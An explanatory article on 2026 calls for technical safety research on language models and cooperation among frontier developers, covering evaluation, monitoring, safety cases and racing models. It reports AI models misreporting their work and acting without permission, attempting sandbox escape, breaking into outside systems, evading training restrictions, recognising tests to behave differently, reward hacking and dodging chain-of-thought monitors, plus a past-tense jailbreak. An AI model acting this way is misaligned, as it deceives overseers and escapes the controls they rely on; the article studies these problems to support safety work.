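# Calls for more technical safety research on large language models and for collaboration among frontier AI developers

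## Frontier developers, safety research and the forms collaboration takes

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of existing writing. The newest ones also write software and operate computers. Researchers, company leaders and governments have called for more technical safety research on these models, meaning scientific and engineering work, rather than legal or policy work, on preventing harmful behaviour or harmful use. They also want the companies that build the most capable models, usually called frontier developers, to do some of this research together, although they sell rival products. In late 2026 the American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not far behind.

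### How developers train a language model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes the stages of training. A developer first gathers text from across the internet, removes duplicates and filters out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the model receives a passage without its next word (strictly the next "token", a word or a fragment of one) and assigns a probability to every candidate. An algorithm then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its parts influence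 one another, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a "base model" that can continue almost any text.

Developers train a base model further to turn it into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, they can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and this written reasoning is called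 the chain of thought.

Developers are uncertain about a model's behaviour because engineers do not program it line by line. They choose a score to train the model on, but the score matches only part of what they want, so a model that earns high ratings by pleasing people can end up flattering or misleading them. Developers also cannot directly read what the model has learned, because its knowledge is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

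Developers' tests cover only a small fraction of what users will try. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Some of the worst behaviour has appeared only in experimental settings and, they concede, may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, no developer can yet offer the quantified assurance that engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to give.

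### The main kinds of safety research

Alignment training is meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Capability research mainly aims to make models able to do more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of alignment training, but it is hard to classify because it also makes a chatbot more useful and so easier to sell. Anyone measuring how much safety research a company does has to decide whether such a method counts as safety or capability research.

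Evaluation measures both what a model can do and how it tends to behave. In capability tests in 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. An agreement that OpenAI made in late 2026 with four outside organisations includes tests of behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine selected models, some of them unreleased, to judge whether they could "covertly work against their developers' intentions", and will then assess whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this.

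Interpretability researchers study the patterns inside a network that produce a behaviour, whereas evaluators examine only its outputs. Goodfire, another of the four, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs to help debug them. If this worked well, it would remedy much of the ignorance described above. For now the techniques require large simplifying assumptions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that they can mislead people who use them badly.

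Monitoring means watching a model while it works. A chain-of-thought monitor, often a second model, reads the written reasoning and flags signs of deception or of a harmful plan. This method depends on monitorability, which is how far a chain of thought lets an observer detect what the model is doing or intends. Developers can reduce monitorability if they reward a model for harmless-looking reasoning, because it can learn to produce reasoning that looks harmless but is misleading. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will assess both monitoring and alignment at OpenAI, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

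Safeguards against misuse by users include training a model to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who the customer is. Anthropic's releases of 9 November 2026 show that these safeguards can be separable from the underlying model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic seems to consider this problem important to customers, since it advertised that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer such requests than its predecessor, though the figure is the company's own.

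### How the frontier developers compete

Frontier developers compete most visibly over whose model is best. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described the frontier as having changed hands "again". Prices also move together. Anthropic cut its top model to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below its previous flagship.

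Frontier developers compete for customers. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reported that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026 from the quarter before, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's stock-market flotation, expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026, while OpenAI expected to take in $35 billion, though the two firms count sales through cloud partners differently. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic floated in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. At that valuation, Anthropic has shareholders to answer to if a rival gets ahead.

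The developers also compete for the same inputs. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) lists concentrated research talent among the advantages that leading laboratories are building, along with custom chips and discounts on large purchases of computing power. That talent includes the researchers who could make models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the sums for computing power at $517 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. His source for the Anthropic figure was a press report, so both numbers are better treated as rough indications of scale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers are planning around orders from the same few laboratories, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

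All this affects safety because a developer that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not.

### Forms of collaboration, from the least commitment to the most

Rival AI companies had begun to organise well before ChatGPT. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition to develop good practice. Apple joined in January 2017 and the Chinese company Baidu in October 2018. Civil-society groups were also members. The partnership produced guidelines and, in November 2020, a public database of AI incidents, but it had limited influence on its members. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying that the partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes.

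Collaboration includes much more than joining such a body. The forms below are listed roughly in order of how much a developer gives up, from only some staff time to control over its own release schedule.

1. Publishing results. A developer releases its findings and lets rivals use them, with no promise on either side. In the week of 20 November 2026 OpenAI put out evidence on how far AI is speeding up its own research, shortly after an account of a larger effect at Anthropic.
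2. Writing papers together. Employees of rival firms sign a common text. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with many outside colleagues, jointly asked developers to preserve the monitorability of chains of thought.
3. Funding outside research. Developers pool money for scientists they do not employ. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million.
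4. Exchanging threat information. Firms tell one another in confidence about vulnerabilities, attacks and worrying capabilities. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that dates from 2023, announced an agreement to do so in March 2025.
5. Testing each other's models. Each developer runs its own safety tests on a rival's model, and the two exchange or publish what they find, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025.
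6. Agreeing common standards. Developers accept the same rules for testing, reporting or security. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.
7. Coordinating pace. Developers deliberately limit how fast frontier capabilities advance, which people in the field call pacing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed it.

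The last two entries describe intentions more than practice. In August 2026, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that no formal agreement to slow down existed. The companies kept releasing models after the September endorsements, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* pointed out in October, and the November flagships followed.

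The order is not strict either. In late 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", pledging to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found no clear means of enforcement. Such a pledge may demand less of a signatory than handing its best model to a competitor's testers.

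### Four questions that run together

Whether the field needs more safety research depends on what researchers still need to learn. Someone can support more research and still think that universities, government institutes or one well-funded company should do it alone.

Whether rival developers should do safety research together depends on what pooling adds to their separate efforts, what secrets it puts at risk and what the law permits. Someone who thinks there is already enough research could still want the companies to collaborate to avoid duplicating it.

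Proposals from late 2026 differ sharply on who should check the results. OpenAI chose its own four assessors and gave them access to unreleased models, source code and staff, an arrangement close to what the field calls embedded evaluators. No rival developer took part. Companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported after a meeting on 3 December. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations on 18 November that call for a larger state role. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing through training and deployment, and give the authorities power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

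Whether development should slow is a separate dispute, though it is the one most often attached to the others. Newsom's package would let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors, which would limit speed without requiring companies to cooperate. In his essay, Amodei combines the questions. He wants outside evaluators to see nearly as much as a company's own staff, rival companies to follow the same safety rules, and governments to agree on how fast AI should advance. A reader can support any one of these and reject the rest. Altman's pledge in reply, "we will do the same", was about the evaluators.

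## The case for more technical safety research on language models

The case for more safety research begins with the observation that spending improves a model's capabilities much more readily than it improves developers' understanding of the model. A developer can improve capabilities largely by paying for more chips, more data and longer training. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) estimated that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these rates imply about a tenfold annual increase in the effective computing power used to train a leading model. They argued that the same spending does not solve problems such as oversight and honesty, because a more capable model is harder to interpret and better at exploiting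 weak supervision.

In 2023 this was largely a forecast, and events have since partly supported it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Greater capability may not have caused these faults, though, since OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it in later releases. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That fits the forecast better, although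 it is the company's own finding.

Testing does not make up for the lack of understanding, because a model that passes every test may still have faults. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of all runs. The chance that n independent test runs all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Ten thousand clean runs therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model that people use a million times a day could then fail 300 times a day. Rare faults are also easy to miss in a small number of runs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had about a 22% chance of seeing no attempt.

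Even this calculation overstates what tests can show, because it assumes that they resemble real use. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues described evaluations for dangerous capabilities as spot checks. A model that fails to show an ability in one setting may show it in a slightly different one, or after further training. Developers therefore need a wide safety margin, which better tests would let them narrow. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI before he resigned in October 2026, argued in The Atlantic that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after release, and that relying on releases to reveal problems "guarantees periodic failures".

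Supporters also want the work to start early, because some problems look simple until someone tries to solve them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box, and so knocks over a vase in its way. An obvious fix is to penalise the robot according to how much the room differs from its starting state. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes made by people or by natural processes. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot is already carrying a heavy box, "doing nothing" might mean dropping it.

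Researchers don't know how much warning they will get of new risks. In 2023 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that future models might behave well only because they were being evaluated. Within three years this was interfering with evaluators' work, as described below. Bengio and his colleagues thought being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon, though they admitted that technical work might not solve the problems in time.

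On this view, companies will underfund safety research relative to its value. Much of it is a public good, which others can benefit from without paying, so each party tends to supply too little. A company that learns how to detect deception in models bears the whole cost, while its rivals and the public get most of the benefit. Spending the same money on capability would give it a better product to sell.

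Developers have a commercial reason to do some safety research. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, count doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, so developers have a strong incentive to work on those problems. They have less incentive to work on faults that most customers cannot see, such as a model behaving well only when it is being tested.

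### Calls for research since 2016

The earliest of these calls was addressed to other researchers and asked for no money. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted experiments on five problems, which they illustrated with an office-cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker.
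- Reward hacking: it disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone when it can seldom ask the owner.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

*Concrete Problems* deliberately avoided superintelligence scenarios because its authors thought such discussions became speculative and imprecise. The paper was influential, but later researchers found gaps in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

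In 2024, Usman Anwar, David Krueger and colleagues at more than twenty universities and institutes published a research agenda specifically for language models, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. It describes 18 challenges, grouped under scientific understanding, methods of development and deployment, and sociotechnical problems (those that arise between the technology and the people around it). It lists more than 200 research questions based on these challenges.

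In a paper published in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, a share they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. The co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They did not explain how they arrived at a third, so the figure is better read as a statement of priority than as an estimate of need. It would also be hard to audit, because their list of research runs from interpretability to reducing bias, and a company could count a good deal of ordinary product work towards the total.

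More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to find out where experts already agreed. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined proposals from the first International AI Safety Report with the agendas of Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. Casper and colleagues updated it after a second meeting in May 2026, with contributors including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The update added societal resilience to the three original research areas of risk assessment, development and control, because the year's incidents had shown that prevention was failing. It also gave higher priority to evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and to ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI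 systems.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, supplies evidence for this agenda, and Casper and colleagues call their own document an "agenda-focused complement" to the report. These documents are less independent than they may appear. Seven of the 14 people on the 2026 Singapore steering committee also co-wrote the Science paper, and Sören Mindermann contributed to that paper, the 2026 Singapore document and the 2026 report. Admissions by developers are in some ways stronger evidence. OpenAI conceded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, even though a company selling AI agents gains little by saying so.

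Casper and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones will achieve little unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them. On sexual abuse imagery, for instance, they consider the science comparatively mature and mostly want developers to use it. The case for more research is stronger for problems that no existing method solves.

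### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluators usually have to build an artificial situation to see whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage a task. They might invent a company, leave a password where the model will find it, and give the model a goal that conflicts with its instructions. Such details can reveal that the situation is a test. Some recent models recognize this, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

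Safety tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction q of the test scenarios, evaluators will measure a rate of (1 − q) × r. With q at 90%, a true rate of 1% is measured as 0.1%. As q approaches 100%, the measured rate approaches zero whatever the true rate is. Running more tests of the same kind does not correct the error, because the model would recognise the same fraction of them.

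Evaluators do not know q, though a model's written reasoning sometimes contains clues. Apollo Research, which is now examining OpenAI's models, found that Claude 4.6's reasoning often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. According to Casper and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This does not show that Claude was misaligned, since it may behave just as well outside tests.

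Casper and colleagues suggest removing cues that let models recognise a test, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI has made part of this a rule for its training runs, under which developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition at which work stops. But developers mostly see this recognition when a model writes it down. If training discouraged such remarks without removing the recognition, measured recognition would fall even as the tests got worse.

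Another approach is to rely less on tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz sets out four claims that Apollo will assess with a team of six over four months:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

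Evidence from internal use is valuable because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But finding no attempts there means little unless OpenAI could have detected one, so the value of this evidence depends heavily on Apollo's answer about detectability.

### Work that people cannot check

Amodei and colleagues used the term scalable oversight for supervising a system when fully checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. Developers already face a version of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People can judge only a sample of the answers, so the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their judgements and score the rest. If the reward model makes consistent errors, the main model can learn to exploit them.

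The cleaning robot's work could be checked correctly, but doing so took too much effort. With language models, reviewers may not be able to check the work correctly at all. A model can now write a proof or a large program that takes an expert days to assess, if they can assess it. If reviewers cannot tell a sound proof from a persuasive wrong one, training rewards both equally, and the wrong one may be easier to produce. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in 2023 that more capable systems could produce "false but compelling output".

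A model's claims are easier to check when an independent record exists. If GPT-6.1 Astra's output includes a claim that it ran a check it actually skipped, a developer can compare the claim with a log of the model's actions. No similar log exists for checking whether a new argument in biology is sound.

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, including in safety evaluations. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10% get past both, the same as with one checker. Models trained on similar data, perhaps at the same company, could easily miss the same faults. Casper and colleagues add that people may struggle to understand and verify an oversight system made up of AI models.

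Researchers can measure how well a checker works by planting known faults in a piece of work and counting how many it finds, but this only covers faults that someone thought to plant. Casper and colleagues list methods to verify that supervising models are trustworthy as a research priority. They also list non-agentic guardrails, which are AI systems that assess what an agent does but do not pursue goals of their own. Such a guardrail would have fewer ways to cause harm, but it would still have to judge work that its designers cannot judge themselves.

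### Safety cases

Evaluation and oversight produce evidence, and someone has to decide whether it is enough. In aviation, medical devices and other safety-critical industries, companies use a safety case to argue that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument has a main claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company", supported by narrower claims that would together make it true, each with its own evidence. Critics can then challenge a particular step, which is hard to do when a company gives only a general assurance that it tested carefully.

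Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed safety cases to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Regulators would no longer have to prove a model dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) took a similar position and applied it to developing a model as well as releasing it.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make that a model is safe into four categories. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Once tests can no longer rule out that capability, the developer can argue that its control measures would stop the model. If the model might defeat those measures, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI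 advisers. Each successive argument depends on less mature research. Showing that a model is trustworthy requires tests that it does not recognise as tests, and relying on AI advisers requires a way to check advice that people cannot check themselves.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

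The technical safeguards start with the training data, which human and AI reviewers should clean. The automated graders that score a model's work should penalise attempts to cheat, but they should not see the chain of thought, so that it stays useful for monitoring. To find gaps in containment, developers should use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes. A live monitor should flag misbehaviour and alert someone on call, and developers should store transcripts where nobody can edit them.

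OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training would make named managers responsible for each training run, IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Under these principles, the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run. Incidents should count in the performance reviews of the managers in charge. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

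This would be a considerable improvement on informal judgement, but it is still closer to a list of precautions than to an argument that they suffice. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft engineer can use known physics and measured failure rates for parts. Nobody has similar figures for how often a new model will try to escape its sandbox, or how often it will succeed. Layers of protection also do not fail independently if the model can search for a route past all of them.

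Mowshowitz doubts that even the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which seems right, since even a failed attempt reveals something about the model. Robinson argues more broadly that AI companies have far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants or airports and should bring in people from those industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

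The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how a company later uses or sells the model. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. It had also cut frontier training off from the live internet. The last precaution is probably the easiest to argue for, because it depends less than the others on knowing what the model intends.

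A regulator or standards body would also need to decide when a developer has to present a new case. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure the level partly by perplexity, which is calculated from the same penalty that developers use in pre-training. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average penalty per token, so an average penalty of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

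Perplexity is hard for a model to game by refusing a task or pretending to be less capable, but it is awkward to use as a legal threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning in steps, InfoCom reported. OpenAI has published its own figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

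### Whether findings carry over to later systems

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that research on today's language models is worth much, because the models that worry people most do not exist yet. Those models may have new designs, new training methods and abilities that nobody has studied, in which case a careful account of a 2026 model could be out of date before anyone needs it. OpenAI's own explanation for why safety cases are difficult, the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", gives this objection some support. Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, also support it. Less than a month after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on the same kind of alignment tests. If results do not hold from one version to the next, they are unlikely to hold over several generations.

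*Concrete Problems* is an unusually good test of the objection because it was written before large language models existed. It used robots and simple learning agents as examples and predicted that similar issues would arise in other kinds of AI. That prediction was largely right. OpenAI now calls preventing models from profiting by reward hacks its first line of defence. Scalable oversight is a more pressing problem for language models than it was for the paper's cleaning robot. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot, which is a fair example of unsafe exploration.

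The proposed solutions have lasted less well. Amodei and colleagues discussed penalties for changing the environment, but these do not appear in published summaries of OpenAI's guidelines. The safeguards described there against harm to outside systems are mostly sandboxes, monitoring and ordinary computer security. Identifying a problem early therefore seems to have lasting value, while a particular solution may not remain useful when the technology changes. Measurements become outdated fastest, because evaluators have to repeat them for every model.

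Today's models also affect later ones directly, because developers use them to generate training data and to grade the work of new models. If a model with a hidden fault helps to train its successor, the fault may carry over even when researchers' findings do not. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should therefore be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, so that they can remove the effects.

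The reply therefore rebuts the suggestion that developers should wait for more advanced systems before studying their safety. It does less to justify research that produces a detailed result about one model but no way to repeat the work on the next. It is weakest for methods that rely on something later models may lack. The clearest case is chain-of-thought monitoring, which works only while models reason in words that people can read, and developers may find it profitable to build models that do not.

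## The case for rival developers to work together

The case for cooperation rests on a mismatch between who bears the burden of safety work and who benefits from it. If one developer keeps its models' reasoning readable while its rivals stop, it bears the burden alone, although everyone becomes a little safer. This mismatch leaves safety research underfunded. It also discourages precautions, because a less careful rival may overtake a developer that takes them.

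### Two developers and a safety result

Two developers can end up doing no safety research even though both would gain if both did some. Suppose each is deciding whether to produce a safety result that would cost it 1 unit in salaries and computing power and, once published, would be worth 0.7 units to each developer.

| | B contributes | B does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | A gains 0.4, B gains 0.4 | A loses 0.3, B gains 0.7 |
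| **A does not contribute** | A gains 0.7, B loses 0.3 | Both get 0 |

If A and B both contribute, each pays 1 and receives two results worth 0.7 each, for a net gain of 0.4. If only one contributes, it pays 1 for a result worth 0.7 to it, while its rival gets 0.7 for nothing. So whatever B does, A is 0.3 better off not contributing. The same is true for B, so neither contributes and both get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The problem gets worse as the industry grows. With five developers, a result that costs 1 is worth 3.5 in total, but still only 0.7 to the company that pays for it.

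The dilemma disappears if the result is worth 1.1 to the developer that finds it. Contributing then leaves a developer 0.1 better off whatever its rival does, so no agreement is necessary. Work on agent reliability is probably like this, since customers will pay for it. The argument for cooperation therefore applies mainly to work whose benefits a company cannot capture.

The example leaves out several things, and some of them make cooperation easier. Real companies face the same choice repeatedly, so each can stop contributing if the other does. Cheating then earns 0.7 once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating earns 0.4 in every round. Cooperating is the better choice if a company values the next round at more than 3/7, or about 43%, of the current one. If the other company takes two rounds to notice the cheating, this threshold rises to about 65%. Companies that can check on each other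 quickly can therefore sustain agreements that would otherwise collapse.

Rivalry makes cooperation harder. The example assumes that a developer does not mind helping its competitor, but a shared safety result may also help the competitor win customers. Suppose sharing reduces the developer's payoff by 0.2. With the result worth 1.1, the developer would be 0.1 worse off if it shared the result and 0.1 better off if it kept it secret, so it would do the research but not publish it.

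### Why racing lowers safety

The example also leaves out speed, which is central to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). The paper models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and avoids disaster with probability s.

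Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the runner-up stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to keep its safety level no higher than Δ/e to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the winner has only a 10% chance of avoiding disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance rises to 50%.

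Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the leader's likely advantage. The expected gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of avoiding disaster is one in three with two teams and one in six with five. A larger μ reduces the danger because skill then matters more than willingness to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

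Racing leaves the firms themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff from racing, which comes to 1/6 when there are two firms and μ and e are both 1. If both firms committed to full safety, the more capable one would still win, because subtracting 1 from both scores does not change their order. Each firm's expected payoff would then be 1/2, three times as much. But the runner-up would be tempted to break the agreement. If it were 0.1 behind, it could win by cutting its safety from 1 to just under 0.9.

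Armstrong and his co-authors also compared teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability, teams that knew only their own, and teams that knew everyone's. Danger tended to rise with knowledge, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up. This complicates the case for having developers test each other's models, since such tests reveal capabilities as well as faults.

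None of these figures is an estimate of real risk. The model has one race and one winner, and precautions in it always cost speed. In later models the race takes many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost that careless ones avoid, careless ones move faster, and only the careless risk losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the payoffs in a race between developers that are always careful or always careless. Here p is the chance that a careless developer loses everything:

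- Two careful developers get 59 points each.
- A careless developer facing a careful one expects 121.6 × (1 − p), and the careful one gets 5.4.
- Two careless developers expect 68 × (1 − p) each.

If p is below about 52%, the only equilibrium (an outcome from which neither side gains by changing course alone) is for both developers to be careless. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be careful. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The developers are then no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. They would both prefer to be careful, and need only a reason to believe that the other will be.

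### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five factors that improve the chances of cooperation. Four of them correspond to cells in the table above:

- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates (0.4 each in the example).
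- Low exposure: a company that cooperates alone loses little (0.3).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by letting the others do the work (0.7 instead of 0.4).
- Shared downside: all of them do badly if nobody cooperates (0 in the example, but much worse if a careless race ends in an accident).

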